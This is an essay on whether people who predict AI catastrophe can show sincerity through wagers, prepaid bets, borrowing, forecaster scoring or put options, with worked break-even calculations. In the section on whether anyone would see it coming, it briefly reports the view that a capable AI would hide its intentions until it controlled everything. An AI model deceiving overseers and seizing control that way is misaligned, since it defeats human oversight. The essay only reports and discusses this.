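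Money could lose value without anyone dying. Imagine a bet on whether AI will do nearly all office work by 2035. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% might expect it to make most goods so cheap that an extra dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to them. They should bet as if the chance were 17%, and a challenger would conclude that they doubted the prediction. An office worker who also thinks the chance is 50%, but expects to lose their job if that happens, might value an extra dollar three times as much in that future and should bet as if the chance were 75%.

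Abundance also affects bets on catastrophe, because it lowers the value of the stake the pessimist would lose. Suppose the pessimist who gives catastrophe a 30% chance also gives 40% to abundance and 30% to an ordinary future. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much in either catastrophe or abundance, they should bet as if their credence in catastrophe were 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.04 + 0.3), or 8%. That is double the earlier figure but still far below 30%. If they were certain that AI would bring either catastrophe or abundance, the two effects would cancel and they should bet at their true credence, though they would have very little reason to bet at all.

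People who give money to AI safety work have a different concern, because they want the money while it can still influence what happens. After a catastrophe it is too late, and once the danger has passed, the work no longer needs funding. In the wager in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the sceptic sent €10,000 straight to PauseAI, a campaign group that the pessimist supports. A donor with this concern can be sincere about the risk and still prefer a donation today to a bet that pays at the end, even at generous odds.

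### Betting that protective laws will pass

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen suggested that pessimists look for bets that pay out in futures where they are likely to be alive, such as bets that governments will adopt protective policies. His examples were a US moratorium on new data centres before 2030 combined with export controls, a meaningful agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI, and a federal AI safety law. Pessimists would win money if the policy passed, in which case they expect to live longer, and lose money they probably had less time to spend if it didn't.

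Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 20% chance. They put the risk of extinction at 10% if it passes and 50% if it fails, and money is worth nothing to them if they are dead. A dollar won if the moratorium passes has a 90% chance of being useful, and a dollar lost if it fails had only a 50% chance. The pessimist should therefore bet as if the moratorium had a probability of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%.

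They could pay $25 for a ticket worth $100 if the moratorium passes. On average they would lose $5, but counting only money they would be alive to use, they would come out $3.50 ahead. The seller doesn't need an opinion about extinction. Anyone who thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance should be glad to sell at $25, so an opponent is much easier to find than for a bet on the end of the world.

One of several objections readers raised to the proposal was that money might be most valuable after middling policy outcomes, when policies are decent but unfinished or fail narrowly. On this view, the danger is over if excellent policies pass, and there is no hope if nothing comes close to passing. Lermen replied that he had been thinking of money for personal spending, while the reader meant money for reducing the risk. This difference can change which side someone should bet on. Suppose a donor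 gives strong policies a 10% chance, middling ones 30% and no progress 60%, and thinks a dollar would do five times as much good in the middling case as in the other two. This donor should bet on strong policies as if their chance were 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.5 + 0.6), or 4.5%, and so should usually bet against the laws they want.

Another reader pointed out that good policy might lead to a safe superintelligence and a world where only a few prestige goods are scarce, so a winner would be alive but have little to buy. Some enthusiasts for fast AI development instead expect money saved now to become extremely valuable. Lermen cites the idea that galaxies may be for sale soon after superintelligence arrives. Estimates of what a dollar will be worth after superintelligence therefore vary at least as widely as estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

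Another objection was that a pessimist who bets on a moratorium ties up money that could have supported the campaign for it, and gives the other side a reason to block it. In the $25 example, the seller is $100 better off if the moratorium fails than if it passes. The pessimist has an equal incentive to help it pass, so the net effect depends on which side has more influence over the law. That effect is trivial for a $100 bet but could matter in a market worth many millions, though companies that build data centres already have far more than that at stake.

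The policy bet is a weak test of sincerity. An observer who sees someone pay $25 for the ticket could simply conclude that the buyer thinks the moratorium is more than 25% likely. The purchase is evidence about catastrophe only if the observer has good reason to think the buyer's real estimate is lower, for instance because the buyer published it earlier. Even then, it shows at most how much the buyer thinks the moratorium would improve the odds of survival. A pessimist who expects a 90% chance of extinction with or without the moratorium and a sceptic who expects no danger either way should both pay up to $20, since neither has a reason to pay extra.

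The bets could also distort forecasts that other people rely on. If enough pessimists were willing to pay $31, the price would overstate the chance of a moratorium until less worried traders sold enough to bring it back down.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasting researchers can instead ask people about extinction and pay them before anyone knows the outcome. The money arrives before any catastrophe, so its value afterward is irrelevant, but it is hard to decide whom to pay.

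*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question honestly, the best way to match them is to do the same. But people could coordinate on a lazy answer. For example, if three forecasters were asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and all wrote zero, they would match perfectly. The paper shows that this temptation disappears if at least one of them always makes a serious effort, the others know it, and everyone expects serious research to lead to the same answer.

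They tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including vaccinations, oil prices and the weather. Some could win a bonus for being close to the real outcome, and others for being close to the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The rest could win a bonus only by lottery. On the main measure, people scored against the panel were as accurate as those scored against reality, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a broader measure, which covered the full range of values each person thought possible, people scored against the panel did slightly worse than those scored against reality. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it would produce accurate forecasts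 of extinction by 2100, since even the panel may have no idea how likely that is.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. People who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, but about three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the AI questions, and it is easier to predict a crowd that mostly agrees with you. One participant, a biology expert, wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that on AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting".

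The scoring rule cannot test a lone pessimist's sincerity because it makes copying the others sensible. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize for matching the others, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and the forecast they expect from everyone else. The model assumes that each forecaster expects the others to be right on average, which makes the two numbers the same. They differ for a pessimist whose own estimate is 30% and who expects everyone else to say 2%. If the prize matters three times as much to this person as the truth, they should report 9%. As the prize grows, their answer approaches 2%.

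Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to improve on this by having people forecast in turn. After each forecast the market may close at random, and nearly everyone is then paid according to how well they predicted the final forecast. The last person has seen all the earlier forecasts, so their forecast should be a reasonable stand-in for the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of markets that settle themselves, comparing them to a bubble with no underlying value. It describes a market on scientific replications whose organisers paid out on the final prices because the experiments were taking too long. The prices predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so this is no evidence that the design works when traders know they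 will be paid on the final prices.

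## Bets in which the sceptic pays first

In a *prepaid bet*, the sceptic pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist repays a larger sum if the catastrophe has not happened by a set date, and otherwise owes nothing. Only the sceptic, who expects to be alive to collect, has to wait for the money.

### The bets people have made

The best-known prepaid bet is between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and probably the most famous pessimist. In January 2017, Caplan announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would lose even if AI had taken permanent control but left some people alive. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person has inherited more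 than $200 from him.

The bet began partly as a joke. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and the champion Lee Sedol and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about 2030, which makes it a poor example of a pessimist betting on a forecast.

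Another reader described an older bet with much harsher terms. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, he should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could also accept, but Yudkowsky plainly doesn't think so. The bet is therefore better evidence of his views than the famous one.

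The largest of these bets is between Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal charities over work on AI risk, and Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI. Grilo published the terms in June 2024 in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He had given €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses in January 2028. As of December 2026, the bet is still open. Grilo guessed that the annual risk of human extinction was one in ten million. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom.

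Caplan (2026) announced in *Bet On It* on 21 April that he had made a bet with Colbourn too. He paid $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan said nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since 2017, but Colbourn had written in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan, without success.

### The pessimist's break-even

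Suppose a pessimist receives $1 now and must repay $*k* after *T* years if there has been no catastrophe. If money earns a real interest rate of *r*, meaning interest above inflation, the repayment costs *k* / (1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money. With a credence of *p* in a catastrophe before the deadline, the pessimist has a 1 − *p* chance of having to pay. The bet is therefore worth taking when

1 > (1 − *p*) × *k* / (1 + *r*)^*T*,

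which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*.

At a real interest rate of 3%, a dollar grows to about $1.47 over the 13 years of the Yudkowsky bet. Half of 1.47 is about 0.73, so Yudkowsky needed a credence in catastrophe of about 27% to break even. Over the 3.7 years of the newer Caplan bet, a dollar grows to only $1.12, so Colbourn needed a credence of 44%.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repayment after inflation | Years | Real cost as a loan | Break-even probability at 3% | Same risk spread evenly |
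|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13.0 | 5.5% a year | 27% | 2.4% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% a year | 44% | 15% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 21% a year | 44% | 15% a year |

All three bets double the sceptic's money, but the two recent ones do so in less than a third of the time. Caplan argues that pessimists should nevertheless find the 2026 bet more attractive than the 2017 one, because AI has developed faster than most people expected. But the 2026 bet is more attractive only to a pessimist whose estimate of the yearly risk has risen about sixfold.

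The formula uses the credence that extinction will happen by the bet's deadline, which most published figures don't give. Alexander's 20% has no deadline, and Hubinger's figure of over 10% covers a decade. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance over the next ten years should turn down all three bets, and so should someone who is 90% sure it will come in the 2040s. On these terms, most of what Caplan calls Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples" would have been right not to bet, and he notes that almost none of them have come forward.

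The break-even probability also depends heavily on the interest rate, and the right rate differs from person to person. Sumner asked in the comments on the 2017 bet how it differed from any other loan, since he would not have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either. He was right that extinction cancels every debt, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 8% above inflation should refuse to borrow from Caplan at 21%, even if they are 99% sure of doom. The 2017 bet was closer to market rates. A $100 bank loan at 6% would have cost Yudkowsky $213 after 13 years. Under the bet he would owe $200 adjusted for inflation, or about $259 if inflation averaged 2%. When a reader emailed Caplan about the comparison with a loan, he replied that he knew all this and that these were the best odds he could get.

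A high expected return on investments makes such a bet more attractive to the person who is paid first. Colbourn wrote in a comment on Grilo's post that he expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double by 2028 if the world survived. Anyone who believes that about their own investments should be happy to borrow at 21%, whatever they think about AI. Colbourn also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much given in 2028.

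Colbourn's stated credence only just fits the bets. In 2024 he put the chance of extinction by the time the repayment to Grilo was due at about 50%, or slightly less. He needed 44% to break even at 3% interest, and would have needed 50% with no interest. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year. If he still thinks AGI has a 90% chance of being fatal, that implies a 9% chance of extinction from AGI arriving in 2026, and he would need roughly another 39% over the following three years to break even with Caplan. He may well believe the risk is rising that steeply, but the bet doesn't establish that he does, because he also had his investments, his cause and the publicity to consider.

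### Spending the money before the end

A pessimist benefits from the money only if they spend it before the catastrophe, but one who spends everything can't repay the sceptic if the world survives. Lermen argues that neither side therefore has a coherent incentive to bet. The pessimist gets a brief and mostly useless period to enjoy the money, and the sceptic has no reason to expect them to save any of it. A pessimist who does save enough to cover the doubled repayment has to leave twice what they received unspent until the world ends.

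The period need not be brief. Yudkowsky had up to 13 years to spend his $100, and even four years is long enough to take a holiday or fund a campaign. The point about locked-up money is much stronger. Suppose a pessimist with $20,000 in savings receives $10,000 under a prepaid bet and sets aside all $20,000 to guarantee the repayment. They can spend the $10,000 before the deadline, but will have nothing left if the world survives. Without the bet, they could have spent $10,000 of their savings and kept the rest. The bet therefore leaves them $10,000 worse off if the world survives and no better off if it ends.

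For those who expect catastrophe, the bet would beat spending their own savings only if the money they set aside more than doubled after inflation, as Colbourn expects his to. A reader of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* objected that Colbourn could have given €10,000 of his own to PauseAI, and that if he did not have it, Grilo should worry about whether he would have €20,000 in four years. Jakob (2023) argues similarly in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* that a bet on the imminent arrival of transformative AI ties up investors' capital until the capital loses its value, so investors who expect such AI soon will just spend more.

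The bet can still help a pessimist who will repay it with something they can't spend now. One reply to Lermen proposed giving the pessimist a year after the deadline to pay. They could then spend everything, expecting doom, and earn the money back if they were wrong. Another reader could not see how this differed from moving the deadline back a year. Under the proposal, a catastrophe during the extra year would not count, so the pessimist would know at the deadline that they had lost and could start saving.

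This works well for small bets. Colbourn doesn't need a special fund to find $500 in 2030, and neither would most people with a job. It fails for sums large enough to change how someone lives. A person who borrowed $250,000 at these rates would owe $500,000, which few people could earn even in five years.

Future wages are also an awkward form of security for this bet. Many pessimists expect AI to be able to do most people's jobs before it can kill them. If they are right about the jobs but wrong about the catastrophe, they will lose their income just before the debt falls due. A sceptic who thinks AI is overrated can ignore this possibility, but one who expects AI to be powerful and harmless should expect many pessimists to be unemployed when the debt is due.

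### Getting repaid

A sceptic considering a prepaid bet has to weigh *counterparty risk*, the chance that the other side can't or won't pay. Grilo expected global shares to return about 5% a year above inflation, which would have turned his €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. Since Colbourn owed him €20,000, the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of that, and he expected about 90%.

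A much smaller risk of default would have made the 2017 bet unprofitable for Caplan. If he could have earned the same 5% elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $188 by 2030, so he needed to be about 94% sure of receiving the $200. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. One of his readers thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle it.

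Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how firmly he believed in the danger. This is a serious weakness in prepaid bets as a test of sincerity, because a sceptic should be most reluctant to pay the pessimists who are most sincere. Someone nearly certain of doom has little reason to keep any savings and may prefer to spend the sceptic's money on trying to prevent it, while an insincere pessimist will save like anyone else and can easily repay.

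One of Grilo's readers thought that if he were almost certain the world was doomed, it would be irrational not to spend everything and repair his reputation later in the unlikely event of survival, so nobody could take such a bet with him in good faith. Colbourn objected that people who use up shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger, and said he valued his public reputation more than the sums at stake. Grilo believed him, and took his altruism as a further reason to expect payment. That kind of trust is reasonable between two people who move in the same circles and have signed a public agreement, but Colbourn would have preferred to bet against an enthusiast for fast AI development, who would have much less reason to trust him.

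Collateral would reduce the need for trust. A house is the most promising kind, because the pessimist can live in it or rent it out while it guarantees the debt, and doesn't have to lock up cash they could have spent. Colbourn offered to use a house he rents out in Manchester, but had heard that a court probably would not enforce the contract. A commenter on the forum warned that a court might treat the bet as a home loan at a very high rate of interest, which could break the rules on mortgages and excessive interest.

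With escrow, a third party holds the money until the deadline. Both sides have to trust the third party, and the pessimist can't spend the money while it is held. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it according to fixed rules, replaces the third party but needs an even larger deposit. To receive $10,000, a pessimist would have to lock up $40,000 so that $20,000 was still guaranteed after a 50% fall in the currency's price.

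*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, a post by forum member bruce (2025), describes another arrangement with Colbourn, which avoids the word "bet". bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US in March 2025, and Colbourn promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. Colbourn would therefore owe nothing after a disaster that killed about 88% of the world's population, although survivors could still dispute the terms. Treated as a loan, the arrangement costs him about 21% a year after inflation, about the same as his other two bets. bruce published the legal wording for others to use because doubts about enforcement seemed to be holding people back, but warned that it was no guarantee.

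The same post suggests that a pessimist could promise a quantity of shares instead of cash. This would suit someone who already owns shares, because their value would rise and fall with the debt. It would be dangerous for someone who relies on a salary. If AI took their job and pushed share prices up sharply, they would owe more just as they became less able to pay.

Large bets remain rare, and both sceptics and pessimists have turned them down. By spring 2024, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on X to take up to $250,000 and repay double in five years, a return of about 15% a year. One person had accepted, for about $30. Grilo's post brought several more offers, one for a six-figure sum, but Colbourn reported that guaranteeing the repayment was proving difficult. Nobody concludes that the sceptics who ignored him secretly fear extinction, since they may not have seen the offer or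 may not have wanted to lend a stranger money on a promise. Those are good reasons, and a challenger who accepts them should not treat the shortage of such bets as evidence against the pessimists alone.

### The challenge to borrow

Caplan's simpler test, which needs no willing opponent, is whether pessimists borrow heavily. He has never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. The argument relies on Sumner's observation that every loan is a prepaid bet, so a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank than from Caplan should go to the bank.

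One participant in an exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, replied that he knew of no loan that would let someone benefit substantially from predicting doom. A borrower who spends the money also loses the means to repay it. Banks know this, so they lend large sums mainly against assets the borrower already has. They will lend a little against future earnings, but these give the lender little assurance because the borrower can go bankrupt.

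Other people have found loans that help a bit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI very soon, wrote that this was why his family had not paid off its student debt. He had also bought his car on credit, with the longest repayment period he could get. He said he would take a cheap $10,000 loan if it required no effort, but he had not made himself research the subject. At least one pessimist has therefore let his forecasts affect his borrowing, although his loans are not very large.

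People with investments have another option, which a reader suggested to Colbourn. Someone with $200,000 in shares could sell them all, keep $100,000 to spend, and combine the rest with a $100,000 loan to buy $200,000 of shares. They would then have the same investments as before, plus $100,000 in cash. But if the shares fell far enough, the lender would sell them to recover its money. After a 50% fall, the investor would have nothing left of the investment, whereas someone who had kept their original shares could wait for a recovery. Colbourn said he had not really heard of anyone doing it.

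He owned property and other investments but had no stable income, and he could not get an ordinary bank loan. Loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, with no promise that the rate would stay below 15%. That explains why he might turn to Grilo. It also suggests that these bets are useful for people with assets that banks will not lend against, and there are not many of them.

In a comment on Jakob's post, the researcher Carl Shulman reported that investors who expect transformative AI soon find cheap 30-year mortgages attractive. But these investors are buying shares in AI companies because they think ownership will still matter once it arrives. Their borrowing is a bet that AI will make them rich, and is very weak evidence about whether they expect catastrophe.

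Even a pessimist with easy credit need not borrow massively. Suppose someone gives extinction a 30% chance within ten years and can borrow at 5% a year above inflation. A dollar borrowed now would cost $1.63 at the end, but with only a 70% chance of having to repay it, the expected cost is $1.14, which is like borrowing at 1.3% a year above inflation. That rate would justify a longer mortgage or slower repayment of student debt, but the borrower still has a 70% chance of owing the whole sum.

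How much more they should spend depends on their credence. Suppose someone has $100,000 to divide between the years before a possible catastrophe and an equal number of years after it. If we ignore interest and assume that a given percentage change in spending always matters equally to them, they should spend 1 / (2 − *p*) of the money before the date, where *p* is their credence. With no risk, they would spend $50,000 in each period. At a credence of 30%, they should spend about $59,000 before and keep $41,000. At 90%, they should spend about $91,000 and keep $9,000. The person at 30% should live somewhat better now and save less, which an outsider might never notice.

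A reader of *You can't really bet on doom* argues that people should save even if they think doom is very likely. If there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, the reader says, you should plan for the 5% chance that it won't, because only then will you need a pension. This is right for campaigners who want to do some good in the futures they can still affect, but it goes too far as advice about personal spending. Someone who was 95% sure of being dead within ten years would lose a great deal of enjoyment by saving as much as their neighbours do.

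People don't behave as the formula predicts, however. *You can't really bet on doom* cites research on spending before death, which found that people who knew they would die soon changed their non-medical spending surprisingly little. Their donations, their investments and how fast they ran down their savings changed moderately. Most of these patients must have sincerely believed their prognosis. The comparison is imperfect, because illness makes it harder to enjoy money and the dying often want to leave some to their families, whereas extinction would leave no heirs. Still, if people with a terminal diagnosis mostly keep to their old habits, we should expect the same from people who predict an AI catastrophe, since their forecast is much less certain and has no medical diagnosis behind it.

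According to the same post, nobody has written a standard plan for living with a high chance of doom, while the ordinary plan of a career, a mortgage and a pension is familiar. A pessimist with children also has to consider being right about the danger but wrong about the year. They could spend the college fund by 2030, lose their bets, and then live in poverty for two years before the world ended in 2032.

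Caplan's challenge is strongest against someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, names a close date and could easily borrow or spend more. The psychologist Paul Bloom met someone close to this description at a festival, a computer science professor who told the audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided answering. He may have thought it was none of Bloom's business. But an ordinary savings plan would be hard to square with a 99% chance of extinction, though not with a 20% or 30% chance.

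## Investment portfolios as bets on AI risk

A person's savings are already a bet on the future, because every investment does better in some futures than in others. An investor who is *long* the market gains when prices rise, and one who is *short* gains when they fall. Cowen gives these holdings more weight than any wager between friends. In the Marginal Revolution post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he recalls asking pessimists whether they were short. Many answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. He thinks this is a poor excuse, because prices should start to fall before the end, and the pessimists could at least send their profits to Somalia for the few years that remained.

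### Five thousand dollars a year

By August 2026 his challenge had become more specific. On Marginal Revolution, he told worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money put options and stay long with everything else, which would not require borrowing. He argued that most bad scenarios would bring great turmoil well before everyone died, and that worriers could cash in their puts then. If the turmoil never came, they could think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy.

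A put gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. A put is far out of the money when its strike price is well below the asset's current price. Such a put is cheap and pays only after a large fall. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a strike price of 70 costs $1. If the index drops to 50, the holder can buy at 50 and sell at 70, for a payout of $20. If it drops only to 75, the put is worthless on its last day.

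The table shows what happens to a saver with $200,000 in an index fund who moves $5,000 of it into these puts.

| Change in the index after a year | Puts pay | Fund is worth | Total | Total without puts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | $0 | $214,500 | $214,500 | $220,000 |
| Down 8% | $0 | $179,400 | $179,400 | $184,000 |
| Down 38% | $40,000 | $120,900 | $160,900 | $124,000 |
| Down 50% | $100,000 | $97,500 | $197,500 | $100,000 |

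Two of these falls have counterparts in 2026. *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reported on 1 November that the Nasdaq Composite had dropped 8% since its peak on 6 October, far too little for such puts to pay out at expiry. The 38% fall is from a speculative essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, summarised in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI, demand for the companies' products disappears, and the displaced workers stop paying their mortgages. Everyone is still alive, so the saver could collect and spend the $40,000. A holder can also sell a put before it expires, and frightened investors may pay a good price for it even if the index is still above 70.

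If a put returns *M* times its price in a crash and nothing otherwise, each dollar spent on it brings back *pM* dollars on average, where *p* is the yearly chance of such a crash. Buying is worthwhile when

*p* > 1 / *M*.

The puts above return 20 times their price if the index halves, so they break even at a yearly chance of 5%. For someone who expects only falls of 38%, they return 8 times their price and break even at 12.5%. In both cases *p* is the chance of a crash in which the holder can still collect the money and spend it. It is not the chance of extinction, and the two can be far apart. Here are four people with invented beliefs about the coming year, all considering the put that returns 20 times its price:

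| Person | Extinction | Extinction with a usable crash first | Any other usable crash | Total chance of a payout | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who expects a sudden takeover | 4% | 0.2% | 2% | 2.2% | Declines |
| Pessimist who expects visible disasters first | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% | Buys |
| Moderate who fears huge cyberattacks | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6% | 6.1% | Buys |
| Sceptic who thinks AI is a bubble | 0% | 0% | 8% | 8% | Buys |

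The two pessimists agree about extinction but should invest in opposite ways, and the most eager buyer thinks there is no danger. An observer who saw only these four portfolios would misidentify who fears AI most, which counts against Cowen's claim that people's shorts reveal their "true soul".

Smith's point about hedges also applies to puts. If an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to the holder after a crash, perhaps because they had lost their job, the break-even probability falls from 5% to about 2.6%. Cowen's puts are therefore more attractive than they look under the simple formula, though again only for crashes that people live through.

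### A boom with a small chance of the end

Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, but who sees a smaller but serious chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers concluded that shorting would be terrible if AI boosts the economy and pointless if it kills everyone.

The first half of this is a good objection to an ordinary short sale, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If the price doubles, the investor loses as much as the shares were worth at the start. The buyer of a put can lose only what they paid for it, so someone who expects a boom can hold a few puts and still profit from the boom. Cowen's proposal therefore answers that half well. His reply to the second half depends entirely on turmoil before the catastrophe, because a put is no use to Chivers if the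 market rises until the day he dies.

Cowen adds, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has lost nothing, because they had not cut their spending and could not have used the savings. This is true, but the premiums still cost money in the future that Chivers thinks most likely. At a return of 8% a year, $10,000 invested at the end of each year would grow to about $145,000 in a decade. Even $5,000 a year is a heavy premium for a saver with $200,000, because it takes 2.5% of the portfolio annually, half of what Grilo expected global shares to earn above inflation.

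The journalist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, doubts that a pessimist's forecast should lead to a short position. People who worry about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. He bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia at their suggestion, but did not take a job at Anthropic for the shares, as they also advised. Some recommend large holdings of out-of-the-money *call* options on index funds, which pay if the market rises steeply. He says these people believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that it might then cause extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, and AI enthusiasts share it. In market terms, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

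Cowen had already ruled out long positions as evidence, calling them easy bets because an investor who is completely wrong about AI can still expect a normal return for the risk. He is right that owning Nvidia doesn't distinguish a pessimist from an enthusiast, and Yglesias himself finds it a little embarrassing that the two views are not easier to tell apart. But if both views imply the same portfolio, a pessimist who holds it is not being inconsistent.

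A mathematical version of this reply comes from *The End Times Portfolio Is Long*, a November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking that *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) excerpts. It models an investor who divides money between a safe bond, an AI stock and another stock. In the simplest case, with only one stock, the best share of wealth to hold in it is

(*μ* − *r*) / (*ησ*²),

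where *μ* is the stock's average return, *r* is the bond's, *σ* measures how much the stock's return varies, and *η* measures the investor's dislike of risk. If the stock earns 5 points more than the bond, *σ* is 20% and *η* is 2, the investor should hold 62.5% in the stock. The chance of doom does not appear in the formula. It affects how fast the investor should spend, as it did for borrowers, but not how they should invest what is left.

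The result assumes that the stock's average return and variability stay the same until extinction, so the stock never crashes first. Cowen would reject that assumption. The result shows that sudden extinction is no reason to sell shares, but it doesn't apply to a pessimist who expects two years of chaos beforehand.

Fear of AI may even be a reason to hold more AI stock. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors buy AI stocks as protection against a singularity, an explosion in AI's abilities, that displaces their own consumption. Similarly, an office worker who fears losing their salary to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit. The worker is betting that AI will be disruptive, but to others the purchase looks like enthusiasm.

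### Whether anyone would see it coming

Many pessimists tell Cowen that the end will come as a surprise, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it controlled everything it needed. Cowen replies that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, the pessimists must expect further events and thought to persuade no investors, which amounts to predicting that their own ideas have stopped spreading. He also asks why the pessimists are so sure now if the next 20 years of evidence would not convince anyone else.

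The first answer assumes too readily that beliefs about AI risk would show up in prices. Many AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent outcome, yet Chen notes that AI stocks trade at extraordinary valuations. An investor who comes to accept a 10% risk of sudden death and a 90% chance of record profits has no obvious reason to sell.

His second answer is better. Someone who has reached 90% through arguments that most informed people have heard and rejected should wonder what they know that the others don't. They may have a reply, such as years of technical work on how AI systems deceive their overseers. But even if they have no reply and are overconfident, they can still be entirely sincere.

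Cowen's challenge works best against people who expect warnings. Many pessimists predict crippling cyberattacks, mass unemployment or an AI-assisted war before any final loss of control, so they can't also argue that they would have no chance to profit. Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" for a single year includes collateral damage such as a major war. If more than a quarter of that probability came from disasters that halved the market and left him time to use the money, his estimate would exceed the 5% break-even for that year. People who expect such disasters should buy the puts, or explain why the premium is too high or why the market would not fall.

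Pessimists might have a good reason to think the market would not fall. A disaster can be terrible and still too small to show up in a broad index. Cowen imagines pessimists dismissing $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs as too mundane to care about, but his own puts would not pay out on that either, because the stock market is worth tens of trillions of dollars. Prices could also keep rising while life got worse for most people, if AI systems ran the companies and traded profitably with each other. The podcaster Rob Wiblin objected that it is hard to know which stocks to short, and Cowen replied that in that case the risk can't be very systemic. An index put removes the need to choose, but it also allows gains at the winning companies to cancel out collapses at the others.

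### Paying premiums for twenty years

Timing is the other practical difficulty. In an earlier version of the challenge, Cowen listed ten bad excuses and suggested that readers ask an AI model what was wrong with them. A writer on the EA Forum took up that challenge, agreed that some protection made sense, and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to insure against a 10% chance of very bad outcomes 4 to 20 years later. Claude considered long-dated puts, far out-of-the-money options, gold, bitcoin and funds that track market volatility, and found that none fitted.

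Investors who correctly foresee a crash can still lose money if they bet on it too early, as happened with volatility funds. These funds hold contracts on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, and the contracts usually lose value while markets are calm. One such fund lost 90% in about five years. The Covid panic of 2020 raised its price only to its level of about three and a half years earlier, so anyone who had bought before that earlier date still lost money.

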